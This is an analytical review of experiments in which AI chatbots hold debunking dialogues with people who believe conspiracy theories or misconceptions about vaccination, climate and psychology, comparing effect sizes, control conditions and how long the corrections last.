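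This experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory had a much larger effect than arguments for it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After arguments for the theory, the share who would publish a favourable post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they privately believe, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. Nobody published anything, so these are again stated intentions.

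A truth constraint needs a way to decide what is true, and these experiments relied on the model's own judgement. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for AI truthfulness standards, warns that every such mechanism will make errors, and that a fixed arbiter of truth could be taken over for propaganda or censorship. It recommends rules that prevent egregious falsehoods but leave room for reasonable disagreement and unconventional theories. The risk of error is small for most of the theories in the four experiments, since the automated fact-check classified 91% of them as false. But it classified 2% as true and the rest as somewhere in between, so a model that argued against every conspiracy theory would have misled some participants.

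## False, vague, partly true and recent claims

If people respond to evidence, an AI that makes only accurate claims should be able to weaken a belief only as far as good counterevidence allows, and only if the belief is specific enough for it to apply. Costello and colleagues suggested that earlier corrections failed because they lacked compelling counterevidence. If so, a debunking dialogue should also do little when none is available.

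The likelihood ratio introduced above shows how large this difference can be. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a gunman had accomplices, and a week after the shooting the police have found none. In this made-up example, the probability of finding none by then is 95% if he acted alone and 60% if he had accomplices, who might be well hidden. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4 × 0.60/0.95, or about 2.5 to 1, so confidence should fall to 72%. A year later, investigators have gone through his phone records and interviewed everyone he knew, and they still haven't found any accomplices. If the probability of that result is only 10% when accomplices exist, and still 95% when they don't, confidence should fall from 80% to 30%. The drop should be 8 points in the first case and 50 in the second, even if the person is equally willing to listen in both.

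Vagueness has a similar effect. The claim "Powerful people are hiding something about the shooting" is compatible with almost anything the police might find, so each finding is only weak evidence for or against it.

### Results by subject

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used software to group the participants' summary sentences by meaning. It found 18 topics, although about 41% of the sentences didn't fit any of them. They then compared the average change in belief across topics, using everyone from both studies who had received an evidence-based dialogue or message.

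| Subject | A typical claim | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing hoax | NASA staged the landings on Earth | −20.6 |
| 9/11 inside job | The US government knew of the attacks in advance and allowed them | −17.5 |
| Secret elite control | A hidden elite controls world politics | −16.2 |
| MKUltra | The CIA's MKUltra programme continues in modified form | +0.6 |
| COVID vaccine harms | The vaccines cause widespread serious side effects | +5.6 |

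These figures have no control comparison, so they can't show that the counterevidence itself worked better on some subjects than on others. Only Study 2 had a control group, and there the effect of the full dialogue did not differ significantly between subjects (p = .274). If the effect were the same for every subject, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

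That test was too weak to show that the subject makes no difference. It put every subject with fewer than 10 people in the control group into one mixed category, which would include MKUltra, since only 16 people named it in Study 2. The result also depends on how the researchers group the subjects, and two other groupings gave p-values of .150 and .716. For the single message, the difference between subjects was just significant (p = .040), but the researchers ran this test and many others after seeing the data.

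The last two rows of the table are based on very few people, 17 for MKUltra and 14 for vaccine harms. In the baseline dialogue in Study 1, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the MKUltra group varied as much, its true average could be anywhere from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 11. These two subjects also had the most extreme results of the 18, and small groups often produce extreme averages by chance. The rise for vaccine harms is therefore poor evidence of backfire.

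The differences among the larger groups are harder to dismiss, because they remained after the researchers took starting ratings into account and appeared in each study separately. The evidence explanation also predicts a large change for the moon landing, since the hoax theory makes specific claims about flags, shadows and film that people have been answering for decades.

### Beliefs that may be partly true

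*Just the Facts* also offers a more direct way to compare beliefs by the evidence for them. Researchers in this field use conspiracy theories as examples of improbable claims, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) notes that not all of them are false. Costello and colleagues gave each participant's summary sentence to Perplexity Sonar Pro, a language model that can search the web. They told it to judge the central claim of a conspiracy and to ignore true background facts, so that a theory about the CIA would not count as partly true just because the CIA exists. The model labelled each belief as one of the following:

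| Label | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False or mostly false | 70.2% | 73.4% |
| Mixed or partly true | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| Plausible or mostly true | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| Too vague to check | 3.1% | 1.1% |

When the researchers analyzed only the false or mostly false beliefs, most effects were slightly larger. In Study 1, the average drop in belief after the baseline dialogue increased from 11.0 to 13.4 points, while the drop in the No Facts condition shrank from 3.8 to 2.9. In Study 2, the effect relative to control increased from 13.2 to 14.0 points for the full dialogue and from 10.3 to 12.4 for the single message.

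This pattern fits the evidence explanation. An AI with facts and arguments did better when the belief was false, and an AI without them did not. But the differences are small, and the researchers did not report testing whether they could be due to chance.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on the other beliefs. In Study 2, 240 of the 903 people held a belief that the model had not labelled as false. For the full dialogue's average effect across everyone to be 13.2 points, it must have lowered these people's beliefs by about 11 points relative to control. The same calculation gives only 4 or 5 points for the single message. The gap between the two estimates shows how imprecise they are, but both suggest that the AI also lowered belief in claims that may be partly true.

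That result can be good or bad, depending on the claim and how confident the person was at first. Someone who is 95% sure of a theory with mixed evidence may be right to drop to 70%. But about 190 people in the two studies held beliefs that the labelling model considered plausible or mostly true, and the debunking AI still had instructions to argue against those beliefs in nearly every condition. One of the 18 subjects was mass surveillance, including claims that the government tracks citizens through their phones. Some versions of that claim are true. Average belief fell for this subject too, so some participants may have ended up with a less accurate view than they started with.

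A single AI model assigned the labels and may have got some wrong. Such mistakes would put some true beliefs in the false group and some false beliefs in the others, so the real difference between the groups could be larger than the measured one.

### Vague beliefs

The AI offered fewer specific facts when a belief was too vague to check. Costello and colleagues counted the kinds of claims the AI made in 1,963 conversations. Specific, checkable facts made up 39.7% of its claims about false beliefs and 28.2% of its claims about vague ones. After allowing for differences between the two studies, the gap was 13 percentage points. With vague beliefs, the AI relied more on general statements, such as "Governments do hide things, mostly for military reasons", and on moral and political claims.

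This is probably because the AI can identify the relevant facts when a theory involves a specific building, date or document. If the theory is that "they" control everything, without specifying who they are or what they did, there is no particular record to check and no event that should have gone differently if the theory were false.

It is less clear that vague beliefs also change less. Only 50 people in the two studies held a belief with this label, and the researchers left them out of their comparison of belief change by label. As the previous section explained, the number of specific facts in a conversation did not predict how much a belief changed, so having fewer of them may not matter. Logical arguments may work better against vague theories. An AI doesn't need to know exactly who the plotters are to point out that a plot involving thousands of people would probably leak. This may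 be why belief in secret elite control fell by 16.2 points, even though few theories sound vaguer.

The sentence people rate may also be vaguer than their reasons for believing it. In *Just the Facts*, leaving the participant's evidence out of the rated sentence did not weaken the effect, but the AI still received that evidence. A broad conclusion can apparently change when the AI has the specific reasons behind it. Beliefs are probably hardest to change when the conclusion and the reasons are both vague, as when someone writes only that the government always lies.

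Some people go further and think that nobody can know the truth about a subject. In Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*, the cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar gives the example of climate-change deniers who believe the climate is too complex for scientists to study, which lets them discount the evidence without examining it. Before more facts about the climate could persuade them, the AI would have to show that the available methods can answer the question, perhaps by describing predictions that scientists made and later checked.

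### MKUltra and the difference between resistance and being right

The chatbot in the 2024 experiments could not talk people out of believing in true conspiracies such as MKUltra, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024). In the MKUltra programme, which started in 1953, the CIA tested LSD and other drugs on people, often without their knowledge, to find ways to control behaviour.

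MKUltra took place, so an AI has no good evidence against it. Someone who still believes in it after a debunking dialogue is not resisting correction. That person and someone who drops the moon hoax theory because of the evidence for the landings are both responding correctly. A researcher who looked only at the change in rating might still conclude that the first person was stubborn and the second open-minded.

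The claim that MKUltra continues today is more difficult. It combines a well-documented fact with a disputed one:

P(it happened and continues) = P(it happened) × P(it continues, given that it happened).

The first probability is close to 1, so the AI can lower confidence in the whole claim only by lowering the second. It can point out that no document or witness has shown that the programme is running now. But the believer can fairly reply that the CIA kept the original programme secret for about two decades and destroyed most of its files in 1973, so the lack of such evidence counts less against this claim than it would against many other theories. The history of MKUltra also makes a secret successor more plausible to begin with.

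Documents from the 1950s are not evidence of what the CIA is doing now, and an AI could explain this to a believer who treats them as proof that the programme continues. If the belief still doesn't change after a good explanation, resistance becomes a more likely explanation. The ratings from the 17 people in *Just the Facts* can't settle the matter, because each person rated one sentence, which may have covered both the history and the present. Some may have been defending the history, and others the claim about the present.

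Researchers could ask people to rate separately the claim that MKUltra took place and the claim that it continues. Someone who responds well to evidence would keep the first rating high and lower the second as far as the AI's arguments justified. A second rating that stayed at 90 would suggest resistance only if people changed other beliefs more after hearing similarly strong arguments.

### Events that are still unfolding

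In the first days after a major event, there may be little evidence against even a false theory. Costello and colleagues tested debunking dialogues at this stage in their experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings. They ran the first 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Trump's life, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. They ran the second 6 to 8 days after Kirk's assassination, when the public knew somewhat more, including the messages the suspect had engraved on ammunition. The analyses include 472 people in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment.

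Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini. A quarter chatted with the same AI about cats and dogs. The remaining quarter read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information about the event and links to news reports.

The models' training data ended before the shootings, so the researchers had to supply information about them in the instructions. The instructions included confirmed facts, rumours already disproved by others, and open questions such as the Trump gunman's motive. The AI had no other source of information about the event in the Trump experiment, but in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to verify facts.

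Even so, the AI told participants in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been killed. Only seven of these people counted as conspiracy believers, and leaving them out changed no result by more than 0.12 points. But this is a serious failure for an AI meant to correct rumours about a killing.

The debunking dialogue had these effects, in points on a 0–100 scale:

| Rating | Trump: compared with unrelated chat | Trump: compared with fact sheet | Kirk: compared with unrelated chat | Kirk: compared with fact sheet |
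|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2 (not significant) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| There are hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) | +5.1 | +2.2 (not significant) |

Subtracting one column from the other shows that the fact sheet reduced belief in participants' own theories by only about one point relative to the unrelated chat. The sheet and the AI's instructions contained much of the same information, so access to the facts does not explain most of the AI's effect. The AI could also use those facts to answer what each person had written, so the result is some evidence for the value of tailoring, which *Just the Facts* did not test. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because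 the fact sheet mostly described the event, while the AI argued against the theories and had much more space to do it.

The AI also adjusted its arguments to the lack of information. In the Trump experiment, the share of its sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in dialogues about older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, recommended credible sources and asked open questions. In the Kirk experiment, its approach was closer to the one it used for older theories, although it talked more about the harm conspiracy theories cause.

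An argument for caution can be a good reason to lower a rating even if it contains no new facts about the event. Someone who is 85% sure of a plot three days after a shooting usually has little to base that confidence on, and the AI can point this out. Costello and colleagues suggest that such beliefs may also change more easily because they have not yet "hardened". But they did not randomly vary the AI's strategies, so it is uncertain which arguments worked.

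#### Later events

The researchers then tested whether the conversations changed how people judged later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Among the 270 believers who returned for a survey about this incident, the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high for those who had been through the debunking dialogue as for the others.

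The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. It concerned a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and 872 conspiracy believers took part. Suspicion about the shooting was practically the same in the debunking group as in the others (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

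The second attempt on Trump's life closely resembled the first, while the church shooting had no obvious link to Kirk, so people may apply what they learn only to similar events. The difference could also be due to chance. Less suspicion is an improvement only if there is no plot. Costello and colleagues point out that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies, and that debunking should fail in those cases, at least if evidence is available.

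#### Why the effect was smaller

These beliefs may have fallen less than beliefs in older theories because little evidence was available. Ratings of the official account support this explanation, since trust in it rose only in the Kirk experiment, where authorities had arrested a suspect and described what happened. But if the amount of evidence were the main limit, the Kirk dialogues should also have reduced conspiracy beliefs more than the Trump dialogues, and the two effects were nearly the same. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points.

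The design also differed from that of the earlier experiments in using Gemini instead of a GPT model and in counting everyone who dropped out as unchanged. About a tenth of the believers left during the Trump debunking dialogue. Excluding them would raise the effect only from 7.0 to about 7.7 points, so counting them as unchanged explains little of the gap.

The choice of participants may matter more. Unlike the 2024 experiments, the new ones did not require participants to have a specific theory or a minimum rating. The researchers asked whether there "might be hidden or unrevealed aspects" to the event, and GPT-4o classified the answers as conspiratorial, possibly conspiratorial or not conspiratorial. They kept the first two groups. The results were similar when they kept only the clearest believers, so doubtful cases alone don't explain the smaller effect.

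The rated sentences may also have been milder. People began about 81% confident in the sentence that summarised their view, much as in *Just the Facts*, but they averaged only about 65 (Trump) and 63 (Kirk) across the conspiracy scales. The gap would make sense if many of the sentences were claims like "the public has not been told everything", which is vague, hard to refute and probably true a week after a shooting.

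Thin evidence therefore probably explains part of the smaller effect, but these experiments can't show how much. To find out, researchers would have to repeat a conversation about the same event later, with the same model and rated sentence, and change only the facts they give the AI.

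## Beliefs about health, climate and science

Many false beliefs don't involve a conspiracy, such as the beliefs that humans use only 10% of their brains or that climate change has purely natural causes. Scientists have studied these subjects for decades, so an AI has far more counterevidence to offer than it had in the days after a shooting. If people respond to evidence, these beliefs should change at least as much as conspiracy beliefs do. But a well-known review of older research seemed to show that correcting false beliefs about science hardly works.

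### The dispute over older corrections

In a 2023 meta-analysis, the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined the results of studies on correcting misinformation about science. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect across 75 studies was d = 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. They concluded that the corrections were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) object in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average mixes two different effects.

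Take an experiment that shows people a false claim and then corrects it. Let N be the average belief of people who never saw the claim, M the average after seeing it, and C the average after seeing both the claim and the correction. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, their answer to the critique, define the effects in this way:

correction effect = M − C

persistence effect = C − N

They then gave the persistence effect a minus sign and averaged it with the correction effect. They call the result the debunking effect. For a single experiment that measures both, it is

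½[(M − C) − (C − N)] = ½(M + N) − C.

The debunking effect is zero when C lies halfway between N and M, so a correction that removes half of the false claim's influence is scored as if it had no effect. If an article raises belief in a herbal flu cure from 20 to 60 and a correction lowers it to 40, the correction effect and the persistence effect are both 20 points, and the debunking effect is zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 pounds not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet did nothing.

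Chan and Albarracín's analysis found a correction effect, on its own, of d = 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50). Simmons used a different statistical model and got 0.48, and 0.39 for persistence. He warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies differ so much. Hu, Lu and Yang reproduced the main results from the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (2025), so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the average effect.

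Chan and Albarracín reply that they never said corrections have no effect. They wanted to know whether a correction eliminates a false belief, which is what they mean by "debunk". Only 28% of the experiments measured both the correction effect and persistence, so pooling the two also let them use more of the data. They add that studies with weak correction effects seem to be missing from the literature, so 0.39 may be too high. This is a good reason to distrust the correction effect, but pooling it with persistence doesn't make up for the missing studies. Both sides accept that corrections reduce false beliefs but usually don't eliminate them.

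Experiments with debunking dialogues measure something close to the correction effect, because they compare believers with other believers and have no group that never encountered the claim. Participants may therefore still believe the claim to a considerable degree even when the measured effect is large.

### Vaccination

The trials on vaccination mostly measure what people intend to do. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer, but who had not received it as far as the parent knew. The parents rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average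 was 27.

The researchers randomly assigned parents to no message, a text of about 600 words from their country's health agency, or one of two GPT-4o chatbots. Both chatbots received the parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and one of them had to keep each message to three sentences. Parents spent at least three minutes on the text or the conversation.

Compared with no message, the agency text raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by d = 0.53, the ordinary chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. All three also lowered parents' average rating of 13 reasons for not vaccinating, the trial's closest measure of belief. After 15 days, the agency text and the brief chatbot still had a detectable effect on intentions, but the ordinary chatbot did not. After 45 days, only the agency text had a detectable effect, which had shrunk to d = 0.17. None of the three increased the number of parents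 who said their child had been vaccinated.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the written material had the more durable effect. The evidence is weak, because they compared each group with the no-message group at 45 days, and finding an effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two differ. The ordinary chatbot did better than the brief one at first and worse two weeks later, which suggests that the results partly reflect chance. About 19% of the parents in the chatbot groups gave no rating after the conversation, compared with about 10% in the no-message group, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

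A larger trial from October 2025, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a similar immediate result. It included 7,368 Americans who either had unvaccinated children of eligible age or had no children yet, and whose intention to vaccinate was below 75 out of 100. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, compared with a conversation about something else. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The differences between the AI and the brochure were not statistically significant.

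The AI and the brochure may still differ in a way the averages don't show. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the AI was more likely than the brochure to raise a person's intention by more than 30 points. A conversation may help a few people a lot, perhaps because they have a worry the brochure doesn't mention.

Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a CDC brochure, but parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot. They also describe a trial in Chinese schools in which parents who could use a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccination than parents who got no intervention. According to the German broadcaster DW, nearly half of the chatbot group later consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with a fifth of the other parents.

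That chatbot was available at home when a question came up, and the study didn't compare it with a good leaflet, so the result doesn't show that conversation works better than text. Beliefs are also only one obstacle to vaccination. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine notes that high costs and limited supply keep uptake low in China even among willing parents.

### Climate change

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* (2025), Czarnek and colleagues asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 did. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worry about the economic costs of climate policy (8%). An AI then addressed the reservation with one group and talked about something unrelated with two others. One of those two groups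 then read about the scientific consensus.

The AI weakened people's conviction in their own reservation, but the consensus message had no significant effect on it. Both made general attitudes more favourable to climate action, with a larger effect from the AI. The AI reduced Republicans' reservations substantially, though less than those of Democrats and independents. About 35% to 40% of the AI's effect remained after a month.

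The consensus message was a weak comparison for the AI because it didn't address many of these reservations. Telling people that scientists agree about the cause of warming is relevant to someone who thinks the cause is natural, but it doesn't answer someone who is worried about the cost of climate policy. The AI could address whichever concern a person had.

In their experiment with climate sceptics, researchers at the University of Queensland used a stronger comparison, a press release summarising a climate science report. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes the changes after conversations with ChatGPT as small, inconsistent and likely to fade. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes had disappeared two weeks after the conversations.

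*Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,405 people who held beliefs against wind farms. After three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, participants agreed less with misinformation about wind farms, were less confident in their own objections and were more supportive of wind policy. Some of these effects faded, and the conversations did not always work better than static information.

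Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 Americans who were concerned about climate change and so had no obvious motive to resist evidence about it. People with this concern often misjudge which personal actions reduce emissions most. Each participant talked to an AI that had climate data and instructions to personalise its advice, talked to an ordinary AI, searched the web, or did nothing, and then ranked 14 actions by their impact.

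The specialised AI group's rankings were off by 4.01 on average, compared with 4.26 for people who did nothing (d = 0.23), 4.23 for the ordinary AI group and 4.18 for the web search group. The difference from web search was not statistically significant. The specialised AI group had stronger intentions to take feasible, high-impact actions than the web search group, but the researchers found no sign that better rankings explained this. The AI may have motivated people by suggesting practical steps, whether or not it corrected a false belief.

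People who care about the climate may have learned so little because, unlike in a debunking dialogue, the AI had no stated misconception to answer. The participants started the conversation themselves and didn't know that a test would follow, so someone who wrongly thought that recycling saves more carbon than giving up a car might never have mentioned either.

### Misconceptions about psychology

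Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, applied the procedure from the conspiracy experiments to psychology myths. Although the paper is about education, the participants were 375 adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, not students taking a course. They rated 16 false statements, such as the claim that body language easily gives liars away, and everyone rated at least one above 50. They then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest.

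One group discussed that misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, for three rounds. Another read a textbook-style passage about it, which the researchers had matched in length to the AI conversations. The control group talked to the AI about pets, firefighters or healthcare. These are the average ratings of the people who answered all four surveys:

| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
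|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

After adjustment for starting ratings, belief just after the AI dialogue was 36.6 points lower than in the control group and 9.8 points lower than after the textbook passage. Two months later, it was 20.0 points lower than in the control group and 8.1 points lower than in the textbook group, though the difference from the textbook group was no longer statistically significant (interval from 17.3 lower to 1.1 higher).

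The AI may well have kept its advantage over the textbook. Corbett and Tangen say that the two groups converged over time, but the gap between their averages barely changed, from 9.9 points just after the session to 9.4 points two months later. The gap mainly became harder to estimate, because fewer people were left and their ratings varied a lot.

Neither the AI nor the textbook reduced belief in the other 15 misconceptions more than the control conversation did, although Corbett and Tangen had predicted that the AI dialogue would. Debunking one conspiracy theory, by contrast, slightly weakened belief in others. This may be because, as they note, people tend to pick up psychology myths as separate errors, while conspiracy theories often support one another.

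### How much a written text can do

The textbook passage produced 73% of the AI dialogue's immediate effect. In the October 2025 vaccine trial, the brochure produced 83% of the AI's effect for sons and 71% for daughters. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the agency text did at least as well as either chatbot. None of these texts was tailored to the individual reader, so tailoring seems to add fairly little for common misconceptions and worries.

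This fits the evidence explanation if many people hold such beliefs for similar reasons, which a good writer can anticipate. Reservations about climate change are more varied. The most common one was the main concern of only 15% of participants. This variety may be one reason the consensus message did so much worse than the AI.

Earlier research on written corrections also suggests that content matters more than format. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, reached that conclusion from four experiments. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* tested a popular recommendation to state the truth both before and after the myth. In two experiments on cancer myths with 1,046 people, this format was highly effective, but no more so than stating the myth first and then the facts.

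### Comparing the effects

| Belief or intention | Study | Effect against control | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | The 2024 *Science* article, January experiment | 16.8 points lower | 2 months: almost no return |
| Psychology misconceptions | Corbett and Tangen | 36.6 points lower | 2 months: 20.0 points lower |
| Intention to vaccinate against HPV | Sehgal and colleagues | d = 0.48 and 0.33 higher | 45 days: no detectable effect |
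| Intention to vaccinate against HPV | *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | 9.7 points higher (sons), 7.7 (daughters) | Just after the conversation |
| Reservations about climate change | Czarnek and colleagues | Less conviction | 1 month: 35–40% of the effect left |
| Climate scepticism | University of Queensland | Small and inconsistent | 2 weeks: no effect left |
| Misinformation about wind farms | Pearson and colleagues | Less agreement | Some effects had faded |
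| Impact of climate actions | Remshard and colleagues | Rankings more accurate by d = 0.23 | Just after the conversation |

The effects in this table depend partly on how the researchers chose their participants, what they measured and what they compared the AI with, so the table is not a reliable ranking from the easiest beliefs to correct (psychology myths) to the hardest (climate scepticism).

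The choice of control group alone can greatly change the size of the measured effect. If Corbett and Tangen had compared the AI only with the textbook passage, they would have reported an effect of 9.8 points instead of 36.6. The Queensland researchers gave their comparison group relevant climate information, so their small effect can't be compared with those from experiments in which the control group talked about pets.

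Converting everything to Cohen's d doesn't make the results comparable, because d depends on which standard deviation is used. Corbett and Tangen's participants all rated their strongest misconception, so the starting ratings in the AI group were close together, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. After the dialogue it was 31.2. The 36.6-point effect is therefore a d of 3.7 using the first standard deviation and 1.2 using the second. In Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation in the baseline group rose less, from 15.6 to 24.6, and in Study 1 they divided by the average of the two. Sehgal and colleagues divided by the variation that remained after accounting for starting intentions, which is smaller than the total variation and so makes d larger.

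In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 149 American students used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about flu vaccination and climate change. On a 7-point scale, misconceptions about the flu vaccine fell from 2.93 to 2.43, while misconceptions about the climate stayed at 2.20. This doesn't show that climate beliefs are harder to correct, because the study had no control group and the students started with few misconceptions about the climate, which left little room for a drop.

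Intentions are also different from beliefs. A parent can stop believing that a vaccine is dangerous and still not plan to get it because the clinic is too far away.

In the table, belief in psychology myths fell about twice as much as belief in conspiracy theories. But within a single experiment in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conspiracy beliefs fell about twice as much as other unfounded beliefs. To find out which kinds of belief are easier to correct, researchers would have to find people who hold several false beliefs equally firmly, randomly choose which one each person discusses, and use the same model, scale and follow-up for everyone.

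### Whether corrected misconceptions return

A misconception that someone has no attachment to could be easy to correct and still come back. For example, someone may have picked up the idea that we use only 10% of our brains from a film and never thought much about it. They lose nothing by giving it up, so a good explanation may be enough to change their mind. But they also have little reason to remember the explanation, because none of their other beliefs depend on it. The myth still sounds familiar, and they may hear it again.

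Corbett and Tangen suggest a related explanation. A conversation can make a correction feel clear and easy to follow, and people tend to accept what they can process easily. If that feeling accounts for most of the change in belief, the change will fade as the feeling does.

Their data show that belief partly returned, but it is hard to say how much. In the AI group, average belief fell by 38.9 points and then rose by 4.8 points over the next two months, reversing only about an eighth of the fall. Measured against the control group, though, the effect shrank by nearly half, mostly because the control group's belief fell by another 10 points even though nobody had given them counterevidence.

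Regression to the mean can explain that fall. The researchers selected each person's highest rating out of 16, which will often be a little too high by chance. In their pilot, answers given ten days apart had an average correlation of 0.73. The control group's average rating for its other misconceptions was about 44. The earlier formula therefore predicts an average of 44 + 0.73 × (89 − 44), or about 77, after ten days, and the actual average was 77.7. The calculation is rough, because people's strongest misconceptions are probably also the more popular ones. The control group's ratings had barely changed just after the conversation, perhaps because people remembered the ratings they had given a few minutes earlier.

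The same drift may have lowered the later ratings in the AI group and hidden some of the belief that participants regained. If it affected both groups equally, they regained about 15 points. If the AI group had already reconsidered its answers during the dialogue and did not drift further, they regained only about 5 points. In either case, most of the correction lasted for two months.

Corbett and Tangen didn't measure how much the misconceptions mattered to people, so their experiment can't show whether the misconceptions returned because people weren't attached to them. The other studies give this explanation little support. People presumably care more about climate policy or their children's vaccinations than about brain myths, yet the effects on climate and vaccination views seem to have faded faster. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted longest, which fits the explanation, but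 differences in method make this comparison unreliable too.

Corrections could fade because people forget them, whether or not they are attached to the belief. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) treats this fading as a matter of how easily people can recall the correction, and found that short "accuracy reminders" made the effects last significantly longer. Researchers could test this with AI dialogues by sending a reminder to a random half of the participants and asking everyone at the follow-up what they remember of the counterevidence. People who remember it well but believe the myth again probably need something other than a reminder.

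## Certainty, importance and group identity

Several experiments on conspiracy theories measured how attached people were to their beliefs. The results are easy to misread because a belief can be "deeply held" in at least four ways. A person may be very certain of it, it may be important to how they understand the world, their friends and family may share it, or it may be part of belonging to a political or religious group or of a prejudice against one.

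Certainty, importance and group identity often go together, but they don't have to. Someone can be completely sure that the moon landing was faked but hardly ever think about it. Someone else may be only 60% sure that a secret elite runs the world but read every news story with that possibility in mind.

Each kind of attachment could make a belief resist for a different reason. Someone who is almost certain needs stronger evidence to start doubting. If a belief is important to someone, giving it up may mean rethinking many other things, and they have probably spent more time collecting arguments for it. (Importance differs from belief relevance, which is how much a belief bears on a particular attitude.) Agreement from friends and family looks like further evidence, and changing one's mind may mean arguing with them. If a belief marks someone as a member of a group, giving it up can feel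 like siding with the group's opponents. People who are prejudiced against a group can welcome an accusation against it whether or not it is true.

In a review, the psychologists Petty, Siev and Briñol treat certainty, importance, moral conviction and centrality to a person's identity as separate properties, each of which helps to predict resistance to persuasion. Conway (2025) draws on their review in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland. People can be certain even when little is at stake. Ten of Conway's participants were 98% confident, on average, in their opinion about the best genre of music before they discussed it with a chatbot.

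### Certainty

In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues measured certainty, importance and agreement among friends and family before the conversations. They then tested, without preregistration, whether each was a moderator, meaning that the size of the effect varied with it. The table shows the estimated fall in belief, in points relative to the control conversation, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each measure.

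| Feature | Full dialogue: low | Full dialogue: high | Single message: low | Single message: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting certainty | 14.1 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Importance | 15.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Agreement among friends and family | 14.3 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 6.0 |

People's starting certainty made no detectable difference to the size of the effect (p = .559 for the full dialogue). The effect was 0.9 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of certainty, with an interval from 3.8 points smaller to 2.0 larger. The estimates from the two 2024 experiments were closer to zero, at 0.6 and 0.1 points smaller. The combined estimate from all three is about 0.4 points smaller, with an interval from 1.7 smaller to 0.9 larger. A standard deviation is about 15 points on the certainty scale, so certainty can't matter much, at least among people who start at 50 or above.

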